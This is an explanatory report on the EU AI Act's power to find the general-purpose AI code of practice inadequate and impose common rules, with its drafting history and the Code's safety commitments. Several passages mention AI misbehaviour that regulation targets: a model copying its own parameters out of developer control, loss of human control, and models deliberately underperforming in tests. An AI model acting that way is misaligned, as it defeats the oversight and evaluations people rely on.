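# The EU's power to find the general-purpose AI code of practice inadequate and impose common rules

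## What the AI Act requires of model providers and how they can show compliance

Companies that supply large AI models may follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. If no code is ready, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, judges the code inadequate, Article 56 allows the Commission to write binding common rules instead. The Commission judged the present code adequate on 1 August 2025 and has never used this power. Whether the power could raise safety across the industry depends first on what the Act already requires of these companies and how they can prove that they comply.

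The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices down to minimal risk. Chapter V covers the models that applications are built on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service on 21 October 2026, recounts that the Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act.

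### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Large language models are the usual example. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly that much computation. The figure is only an indicator. A model trained with ten times as much computation is still outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold qualifies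 if it can perform a wide enough range of tasks. The guidelines set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it has its offices. Offering a model over the internet or as a free download counts as placing it on the market. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. Under the same FAQ, internal use also counts if the model is essential to a product or service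 for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that an unreleased model is out of scope.

The Act places extra duties on providers of a smaller group of models that it treats as posing systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing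 capacity well ahead, they may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

A provider may contest the classification by showing that its model lags behind the leading ones, but it cannot succeed by pointing to its own safeguards. In the European Commission's reading, safeguards help a provider meet its duty to mitigate risk but do not remove it, and the extra duties apply while the provider contests the classification.

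The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed. The Commission had, however, listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the threshold, but the Commission can do so by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law. A higher threshold would free some models from the extra duties altogether, which would reduce their providers' legal obligations more surely than any weakness in a code.

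### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53(1) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, according to the 27 July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must prepare separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

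Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

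Safety obligations start with Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk and adds four further duties (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page). The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes running and documenting adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they arise from the model's development, release or use.

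The remaining two duties concern incidents and security. Providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of its developer's control. Providers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. As the Commission reads the Act, providers must assess and mitigate risk from the start of the large pre-training run for as long as the model is in use.

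### Who enforces them, and from when

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, although national authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the Act, can request information through the AI Office. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page, every reference to the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The AI Board is a separate advisory body of member-state representatives. When the Commission assesses a code of practice, for instance, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that it thinks poses systemic risk.

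The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and it said it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

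A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act, and the European Commission will not insist on retraining where that is impossible or disproportionate. The Commission treats everything a provider later builds on the same large pre-training run as the same model, and applies the 2027 date to such models throughout their lifecycle. A version released in 2026 but built on such a model's pre-training run therefore appears to share the later deadline.

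### Three ways to show compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give providers the same options for showing compliance, the first with the general duties and the second with the systemic-risk duties. A provider may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once one exists, the provider may comply with the standard instead. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

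Most of the large companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company can also sign only part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by alternative means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

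Signing the code has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories keep to the code, and when it sets a fine it may give a signatory credit for the commitments it has carried out. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. But signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a given document has met the duties it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must disprove conformity. Without it, a signatory must still show that it complies, although the code gives it a recognised way to do so.

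Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, gives a presumption of conformity to AI systems and general-purpose models that meet standards whose references have been published in the EU's Official Journal. The articles on codes provide no such presumption, only that providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. A standard also goes through a more formal process than a code. The Commission requests the standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover, recognised standards bodies draft it, and the Commission checks the finished text against the law before publishing the reference.

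This process has not started for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not issued a request as of October 2026 and was pointing providers to the code instead. The choice seems deliberate, since MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission wanted to test the code first.

The record on high-risk AI systems suggests that standards for general-purpose models would take years to produce if the Commission changed its mind and requested them. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards available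 by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, while the others were still in development. At the same pace, a request for general-purpose models issued in December 2026 would produce its first standard in the spring of 2030.

If standards are late or poor, the Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41, but only if it has first requested standards. These specifications are distinct from the common rules in Article 56. The Commission's guidelines call the code "a temporary tool" until standards arrive, but for now it is the only detailed account of how to comply that the Commission has endorsed.

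### The industry floor

The industry floor is the lowest level of safeguards that a provider on the EU market can keep without breaking the law, however careful other companies are. The Act fixes this floor much more firmly for some duties than for others. For example, the technical documentation must contain at least the items listed in an annex to the Act, and the training summary must follow a template that the AI Office provides. A provider that leaves out a required item has plainly fallen short, whichever way it chose to show compliance.

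Article 55 has no such list. It does not specify how much testing is enough, how much risk may remain, or when a company must not release a model. Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" rule out doing nothing, but they still leave companies a lot of discretion. Suppose two companies each have a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. One has its own staff test the model for a week, trains it to refuse the obvious questions and releases it. The other brings in outside experts for three months, decides in advance what result would be too dangerous, and releases the model only once it is well below that threshold. Both can say they have assessed and mitigated a systemic risk.

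How strict the Act's minimum requirements are depends on which document fills in the detail and whom that document binds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, add safety margins, and go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable. They also write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so each company partly sets its own standard. The Code commits only those who sign it. The European Commission suggests that other providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, but it does not tell them to close those gaps. Common rules under Article 56 would apply to every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code.

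## 2023 to 2024: How the fallback power was written into Article 56

The power to impose common rules entered the AI Act late in the negotiations, as part of a deal over whether the law should place binding duties on AI models at all. Until November 2023, neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice for models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis published soon after the final deal, describes their starting positions. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It wanted to extend some requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems and leave the details to an implementing act, a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. Providers could have avoided these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

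The Parliament's position of June 2023 put the duties into the law itself. It would have required developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for large general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove.

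### The dispute over self-regulation

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in late 2023 and negotiated for the member states. It proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy rejected this in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint "non-paper", or informal position document. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document with details such as the number of parameters, the intended uses and the results of bias studies and security tests.

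The three governments wanted no penalties at first. Their proposal would have let the EU create penalties after an impact assessment if companies repeatedly broke the transparency requirements of their codes and did not correct the breaches. The proposal had no remedy for a code that was too weak. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed the governments' change of course to pressure from AI companies at home.

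Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, refused to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models. As Briganti reported in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023), he wanted "clear obligations" backed by penalties, and objected that the three governments gave companies no incentive to respect rules the companies had set themselves. He cited the turmoil at OpenAI that month as evidence that the companies' own governance was unstable. A few days before the non-paper, Benifei had mentioned the option of leaving foundation models out of the law and dealing with them through a new AI body and implementing acts. But he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

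The Commission then offered a compromise with both tiers and codes, but it did not settle the matter. At a meeting on 27 November, the Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for those with systemic risk. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Spanish presidency did not intend to go beyond codes.

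The draft that the presidency sent to member states the next day, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), went somewhat further. It contained what the presidency called "only very limited obligations", together with codes of practice for showing compliance. Providers of models with systemic risk would have had to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. They would also have had to "engage with the Commission" to help get codes written. A company that followed a code approved by the Commission would have received a presumption of conformity. The draft gave the Commission no power to write its own rules if the companies produced no code, or a poor one.

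### The fallback appears

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on foundation models during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the agreement was close to the Commission's compromise and that codes would complement the binding rules without replacing them. The Parliament had secured duties in the law itself, while the three governments had secured codes as the main way to meet them.

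The fallback power was in the text by 26 January 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text* (2024) set out the full compromise, including a draft Article 52e that later became Article 56. The final negotiations were private, so the drafts show roughly when the power was added but not who asked for it. *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ansari, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. The Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March. Some of the wording changed again before publication.

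| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Text of 26 January 2024 | Act as published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect of following a code | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission has approved the code | Providers may rely on the code to show compliance | Same as January |
| Duty on companies to help produce codes | Yes, for models with systemic risk | None | None |
| Test for the code | Whether it contributes to the proper application of the Act | Whether it covers the legal duties, including the issues listed in paragraph 2 | Whether it covers the legal duties |
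| Companies outside a code | Show alternative adequate means, which may include other self-regulatory schemes | Show alternative adequate means for the Commission's approval | Show alternative adequate means for the Commission's assessment |
| If the code is missing or inadequate | No provision | The Commission may adopt common rules | Same as January |
| Deadline for the code | None | When the Act becomes applicable | Ready by 2 May 2025, with the fallback available if no code is final by 2 August 2025 |

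The November draft required companies to help with the codes and offered a legal benefit to those that followed them, but the January text dropped both provisions. Whether or not the negotiators saw this as an exchange, the fallback now gave companies much of the same incentive to cooperate, since those that stalled or wrote a weak code risked having the Commission write the rules for them.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to a precedent for this arrangement in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which codes help platforms reduce risk and are backed by enforceable rules. The January text also included a similar fallback for codes on labelling AI-generated content, but it applied only if the Commission found a code inadequate, while the fallback for models also applied if there was no code.

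### What Article 56 requires of a code

Most of Article 56 is addressed to the AI Office and the AI Board. They "shall aim to ensure" that a code has certain features, which obliges them only to try. The paragraphs below follow the 2024 wording on ai-act-law.eu.

Under paragraph 2, a code should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so it may go further than the law. It should explain how providers keep their documentation up to date and how detailed the summary of training content should be. For models with systemic risk, it should identify the types of risk and their sources, and set out how providers assess, manage and document them. These measures must be "proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability. They must also allow for risks emerging at different points, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it.

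An EU law's recitals explain its purpose but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 116, codes should "reflect the state of the art" and take account of a range of perspectives. The AI Office should work with national authorities and could consult civil society and outside experts, including the scientific panel.

Under paragraph 4, a code should state specific objectives and contain commitments or measures to reach them. It should also include key performance indicators, meaning measurable signs of progress, but only "as appropriate", so a code without them could still satisfy the paragraph. For a cybersecurity commitment, an indicator might be the share of staff with access to a model's parameters, or the time a company takes to detect a simulated break-in. The AI Office and the Board should also see that a code takes account of everyone with an interest in it, including people the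 models affect.

Under paragraph 5, participants should report regularly to the AI Office on the measures they have taken and the results, measured against the indicators where there are any. The indicators and reporting commitments should reflect differences in size and capacity, so a small company may have less to report than a large one. Without good reports, the authorities would have little evidence of whether a code was working.

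Before the AI Omnibus rewrote it in July 2026, paragraph 6 required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, publish their assessment of its adequacy, and regularly monitor whether it achieved its objectives. It also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union".

The Act did not define "general validity". On a strong reading, an approved code would have become the only accepted way for any provider to show compliance, including those that had refused to sign. On a weaker reading, approval would only have confirmed that signatories could rely on the code throughout the EU. The strong reading would have let the Commission set a minimum standard for the whole industry by approving a good code, without first finding it inadequate.

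Under paragraph 8, the AI Office should encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge. The paragraph sets no timetable, and Article 56 does not expressly require a new adequacy assessment after each revision. The monitoring duty in paragraph 6 still applies, so the authorities can review a code again without waiting for a revision.

### Two triggers and a power the Commission need not use

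Paragraph 9 contains the fallback. It gives the Commission the power to adopt common rules in two situations.

The first trigger is that a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. This is mainly a question of fact. The Code missed the earlier deadline of 2 May, but it was published on 10 July 2025, so this trigger no longer applied.

The second trigger is that the AI Office "deems" a code "not adequate" after the assessment under paragraph 6. The Office must judge the code's content, and its judgement could change as models and safeguards develop. Whether the August 2025 date also limits this trigger is debatable. Recital 117 kept the older phrase "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", in a position where it seems to apply to both triggers.

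Under the 2024 wording, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together, but the second trigger, a finding that the code was inadequate, depended on the AI Office alone. Legally, the AI Office means the Commission, so the Commission's own finding that a code is inadequate gives it the power to replace that code. Member states vote on the draft rules afterwards, in a committee.

In either situation the Commission "may" provide common rules, but Article 56 does not oblige it to. By contrast, under the same January 2024 text, the Commission "shall" amend the computing threshold for systemic risk when necessary, which the Council of the European Union described as an obligation. Recital 117 presents approving a code and adopting common rules as alternatives that the Commission "may decide" on, which leaves it free to do neither. The Commission could therefore publish a finding that a code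 is inadequate and then ask the companies to improve it, without drafting any rules itself.

Common rules would cover "the implementation of the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55, including the issues listed in Article 56(2). Within the legal limits on implementing acts, the Commission could use them to specify how a company must evaluate a model or protect it from theft, but not to add a new duty simply because it thought one desirable.

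### Coverage and stringency

The adequacy test is less demanding than it sounds. Under paragraph 6, the assessors check whether a code covers the legal duties and whether it achieves its objectives. These are the code's own objectives, stated under paragraph 4, so the test is easier to meet if they are modest. Neither check compares the code with the best safeguards companies could practicably adopt.

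For example, to protect a model against theft, one code might require companies to encrypt the model's parameters and limit which employees can access them. A stricter code might require defences that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Both codes would pass if coverage only means that a code must address cybersecurity.

The drafting history gives this narrow reading some support. In its January 2024 note to the ambassadors, the Council's presidency described the fallback as a response to codes that are "inadequate to cover the obligations". It did not mention codes that cover the obligations but could be stricter.

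A code can hardly cover a duty if it leaves out the standard that the duty contains, and several of the duties contain one. Article 55 requires model evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", so a code that relied on tests which newer models could all pass, whatever their dangers, would not cover that duty. This is probably the most useful phrase for an assessor judging stringency, because its meaning changes with the science without any amendment to the law. Its main weakness is that in Article 55 it describes the methods of evaluation and not the safeguards that follow, so a code could demand excellent testing but little action on the results. Recital 116 applies the phrase to codes as a whole, but a recital can only help to interpret a duty. The state of the art also depends partly on the choices of a handful of companies, because they develop many of the methods.

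The requirement in paragraph 2 that measures be proportionate to the risks is broader, because it covers safeguards as well as testing. As models become more dangerous, a measure that was once proportionate may no longer be. But companies can also argue that costly precautions are disproportionate, especially where a harm would be severe but its probability is low or unknown.

The January text required the assessors to check that a code covered the duties "including the issues listed in paragraph 2", which would have brought proportionality directly into the test. The published Act dropped those words from paragraph 6 but kept similar ones in paragraph 9. An assessor can still argue that covering the duties includes addressing the issues in paragraph 2, but the argument now needs an extra step.

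Article 55 requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection. What is adequate depends on who might attack and how much damage a theft could do. The Act does not specify which attackers a company must be able to resist, so one assessor could reasonably find encryption and access limits inadequate for a model that a hostile state would want to steal, while another could accept the same measures.

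Companies also have a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and a commitment that leaves a risk as high as before does not mitigate it, however carefully the company documents the process. If companies kept every commitment in a code and serious incidents continued, the authorities would have grounds to conclude that the code did not achieve its objectives or cover the duty to mitigate.

These words let the Commission reject a weak code or accept one that many safety researchers would consider too lenient. Either way, it must base its judgement on a duty in Article 53 or 55. If a code fully met those duties but demanded less than the most careful companies already do, the Commission would have no legal basis for calling it inadequate.

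## November 2024 to July 2025: Drafting the Code and settling how much it demands

The AI Office had outside experts write the Code. It called for participants on 30 July 2024, sorted them into four working groups and appointed the groups' chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Commission's account of the process. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release that accompanied the final version, reports that 13 independent experts developed the text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups.

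Three of the four groups worked on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance inside companies. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second. The chairs also met member states and the Parliament, and held separate workshops for model providers.

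Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December. The third was due in mid-February 2025 but did not appear until March, and the drafters missed the legal deadline of 2 May. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, 23 days before it could have written common rules if there were still no code.

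The second draft of the Code had many key performance indicators, but the third removed them all, mostly because the chairs thought companies could game them. For example, one indicator would have counted the engineering hours a company spent on drawing out a model's full abilities, and a company could have increased those hours without learning anything. The chairs tightened the reporting commitments instead. As a result, the AI Office has to use companies' written reports to judge whether the Code achieves its objectives, with no agreed figures to compare.

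### What the final Safety and Security chapter requires

The Code's safety requirements are in ten commitments, set out in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and limit the risks of its models. It must have the framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

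Before releasing a model, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

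The rules on testing are fairly demanding. Companies must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly when tested. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though only as an example.

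The chapter puts only loose limits on the risk tiers each company sets for itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

Suppose one company sets its next cyberattack tier at a model that can break into a small firm's network unaided, and another sets it at a model that can shut down a national power grid. Both tiers are measurable, and neither company's model has reached its own. The first company would have to strengthen its safeguards much earlier. The AI Office could object that the second company justified its tier poorly, but the chapter sets no tier that the Office could compare it with.

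CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must at least set their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. This constraint is limited, because a signatory can revise its framework if it records what it changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could therefore loosen its risk tiers shortly before a launch, but it would leave a record that the AI Office could question.

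Safeguards against misuse must be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them. The chapter lists eight examples, including filtering the training data, training a model to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users. A company can choose among them or use something else.

Protection against theft comes closer to a fixed minimum. Each company names the attackers it intends to resist, but these must include insiders and capable criminal hackers. The glossary describes such hackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting the model's parameters, requiring multi-factor authentication and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. A company may replace a measure only with one that achieves the same objective. It must defend against a foreign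 state only if it expects such an attack. The entire security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one that anybody can download.

Independent outside evaluators must test a model as part of the full assessment, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. However, the older model need not have gone through the Code's assessment if it was released before the Code was published, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

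The second exception applies if a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. This exception is easier to interpret loosely, since the company runs the search and applies the criteria. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

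Companies report all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, which contains their reasons for release, their test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. They normally deliver it by the day of release. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released.

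The deadlines for reporting serious incidents give the company little discretion. It has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Updates are due every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

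### What changed after the third draft

The detailed measures in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show that the last round of drafting made the text more demanding in some places and less demanding in others.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | At least one tier at which each listed risk is unacceptable | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Weaker |
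| Decision to proceed | The company's risk criteria inform the decision | The company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Stronger |
| Security level | At least SL3 on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation | The company's own goal, covering at least insiders and non-state hackers | Weaker |
| Security measures | Illustrative examples | Listed measures or equivalents | Stronger |
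| Outside testing before release | Risk assessment including model tests, from November 2025 | Model tests only, with no grace period | Mixed |
| Early check on each new model | Risk forecasts and plans due four weeks after notification | No separate check | Weaker |
| Updates to Model Reports | After a material change in risk | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Stronger |
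| Risks to fundamental rights and society | On a list for "potential consideration" | Part of the compulsory search for risks | Stronger |
| Staff who report risks | A commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Incident records | Kept for three years | Kept for five years | Stronger |

The most important losses for the industry floor were the reference points outside the companies. The third draft would have required acceptance criteria to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance where it existed. It would also have let the AI Office list evaluation methods that no longer counted as state of the art. An assessor could have used these provisions to show that a company's threshold or test did not match accepted practice. The final text still requires companies to read the chapter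 in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the Office could restore some of these reference points by publishing guidance.

The final chapter dropped the RAND level, but this probably matters less than it seems, because RAND's SL3 and the final glossary both describe well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The third draft and the final chapter also both made protection against stronger attackers depend on whether the company foresaw them. But only the third draft specified the level of security the company would then need (SL4).

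### Did the threat of common rules give the drafters leverage?

In theory, the Commission's power to impose common rules gave companies a reason to accept a fairly strict code, but there is little public evidence that it influenced them. The third draft's preamble mentions monitoring, reviewing and updating the Code under Article 56 but not common rules, and the Commission does not appear to have publicly threatened to impose them.

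The five-page lobbying paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that many provisions were too complex, too rigid or "beyond AI Act requirements". It does not discuss what the Commission might impose in place of the Code either.

The final text met several of the paper's requests. It dropped the separate check on each new model and an expectation that companies test multilingual models in all major European languages, and it made the required qualifications for evaluators "indicative". The paper also wanted outside testing to be optional, but the chairs kept it compulsory, with exceptions. They kept harmful manipulation on the list of compulsory risks, which the paper had opposed, with a definition focused on large populations and powerful people. The paper wanted no reporting of near misses, but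 under the final text companies include data on them when it is connected to a serious incident. Other participants may have asked for the same changes, so the paper did not necessarily cause them.

Companies also had leverage, because signing the Code was voluntary and they could ask for more time. Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reported that a group of companies called in early July for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models. The Code was late, and companies said they could not prepare before August. A company that thinks it can get a delay has less reason to fear common rules. The EU faced pressure from the United States too. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reported that US technology companies were campaigning against European regulation and that President Trump had called in February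 for tariffs on countries that hindered American firms.

People who had negotiated the Act made the clearest demand that the Commission use its power. In March, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). A rejection would have allowed the Commission to impose common rules. The signatories included Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency in the final negotiations, and members of parliament from several parties.

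They objected that the third draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This was slightly overstated, since the draft did require companies to take up other systemic risks they could reasonably foresee. But it described such risks as matters for potential consideration, while the final chapter explicitly required companies to search for them. On this issue, political pressure came before a stricter text. The fallback may have come up in private talks with companies, but the public arguments were about what the Act allowed.

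### Too weak or too strict

The argument over outside testing went back to the first draft, which called for independent tests before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for external audits. The lobbying paper made the same point, citing a recital that lets companies choose internal or external testing. It added that qualified evaluators were scarce and their methods immature.

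The think tank interface (2025) replied that strict third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of the safety process. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the third draft's tighter limits on opting out of them. The legal objection has some merit, because Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it. The objection would be stronger against common rules, which cannot add to the duties in the Act. Replacing the Code with common rules could therefore put third-party assessments at risk.

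The Ada Lovelace Institute otherwise criticised the third draft, finding its safeguards "considerably diluted" from the first, with fewer risks in scope and weaker protection for whistleblowers. It also said the draft relied largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary international commitments. If so, the Code would do more to hold careful companies to their existing standards and raise others to that level than to make the careful ones improve.

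A separate dispute arose in the last week before publication. The second draft had required companies to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or mitigate risk. In early July a Commission presentation indicated that the public transparency provisions would be removed entirely, according to the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), which introduced a joint letter of protest from authors and civil society groups. On 9 July a cross-party group of lawmakers challenged the Commission over the "last-minute removal of key areas" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). They also complained that the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk had become weaker.

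The text published the next day did require companies to publish summaries, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This condition weakens the requirement, because a company can argue that its unredacted report to the AI Office is enough. Outsiders would then have little with which to check either the company or the Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, however, treated the requirement as firm, and as a significant improvement on current practice.

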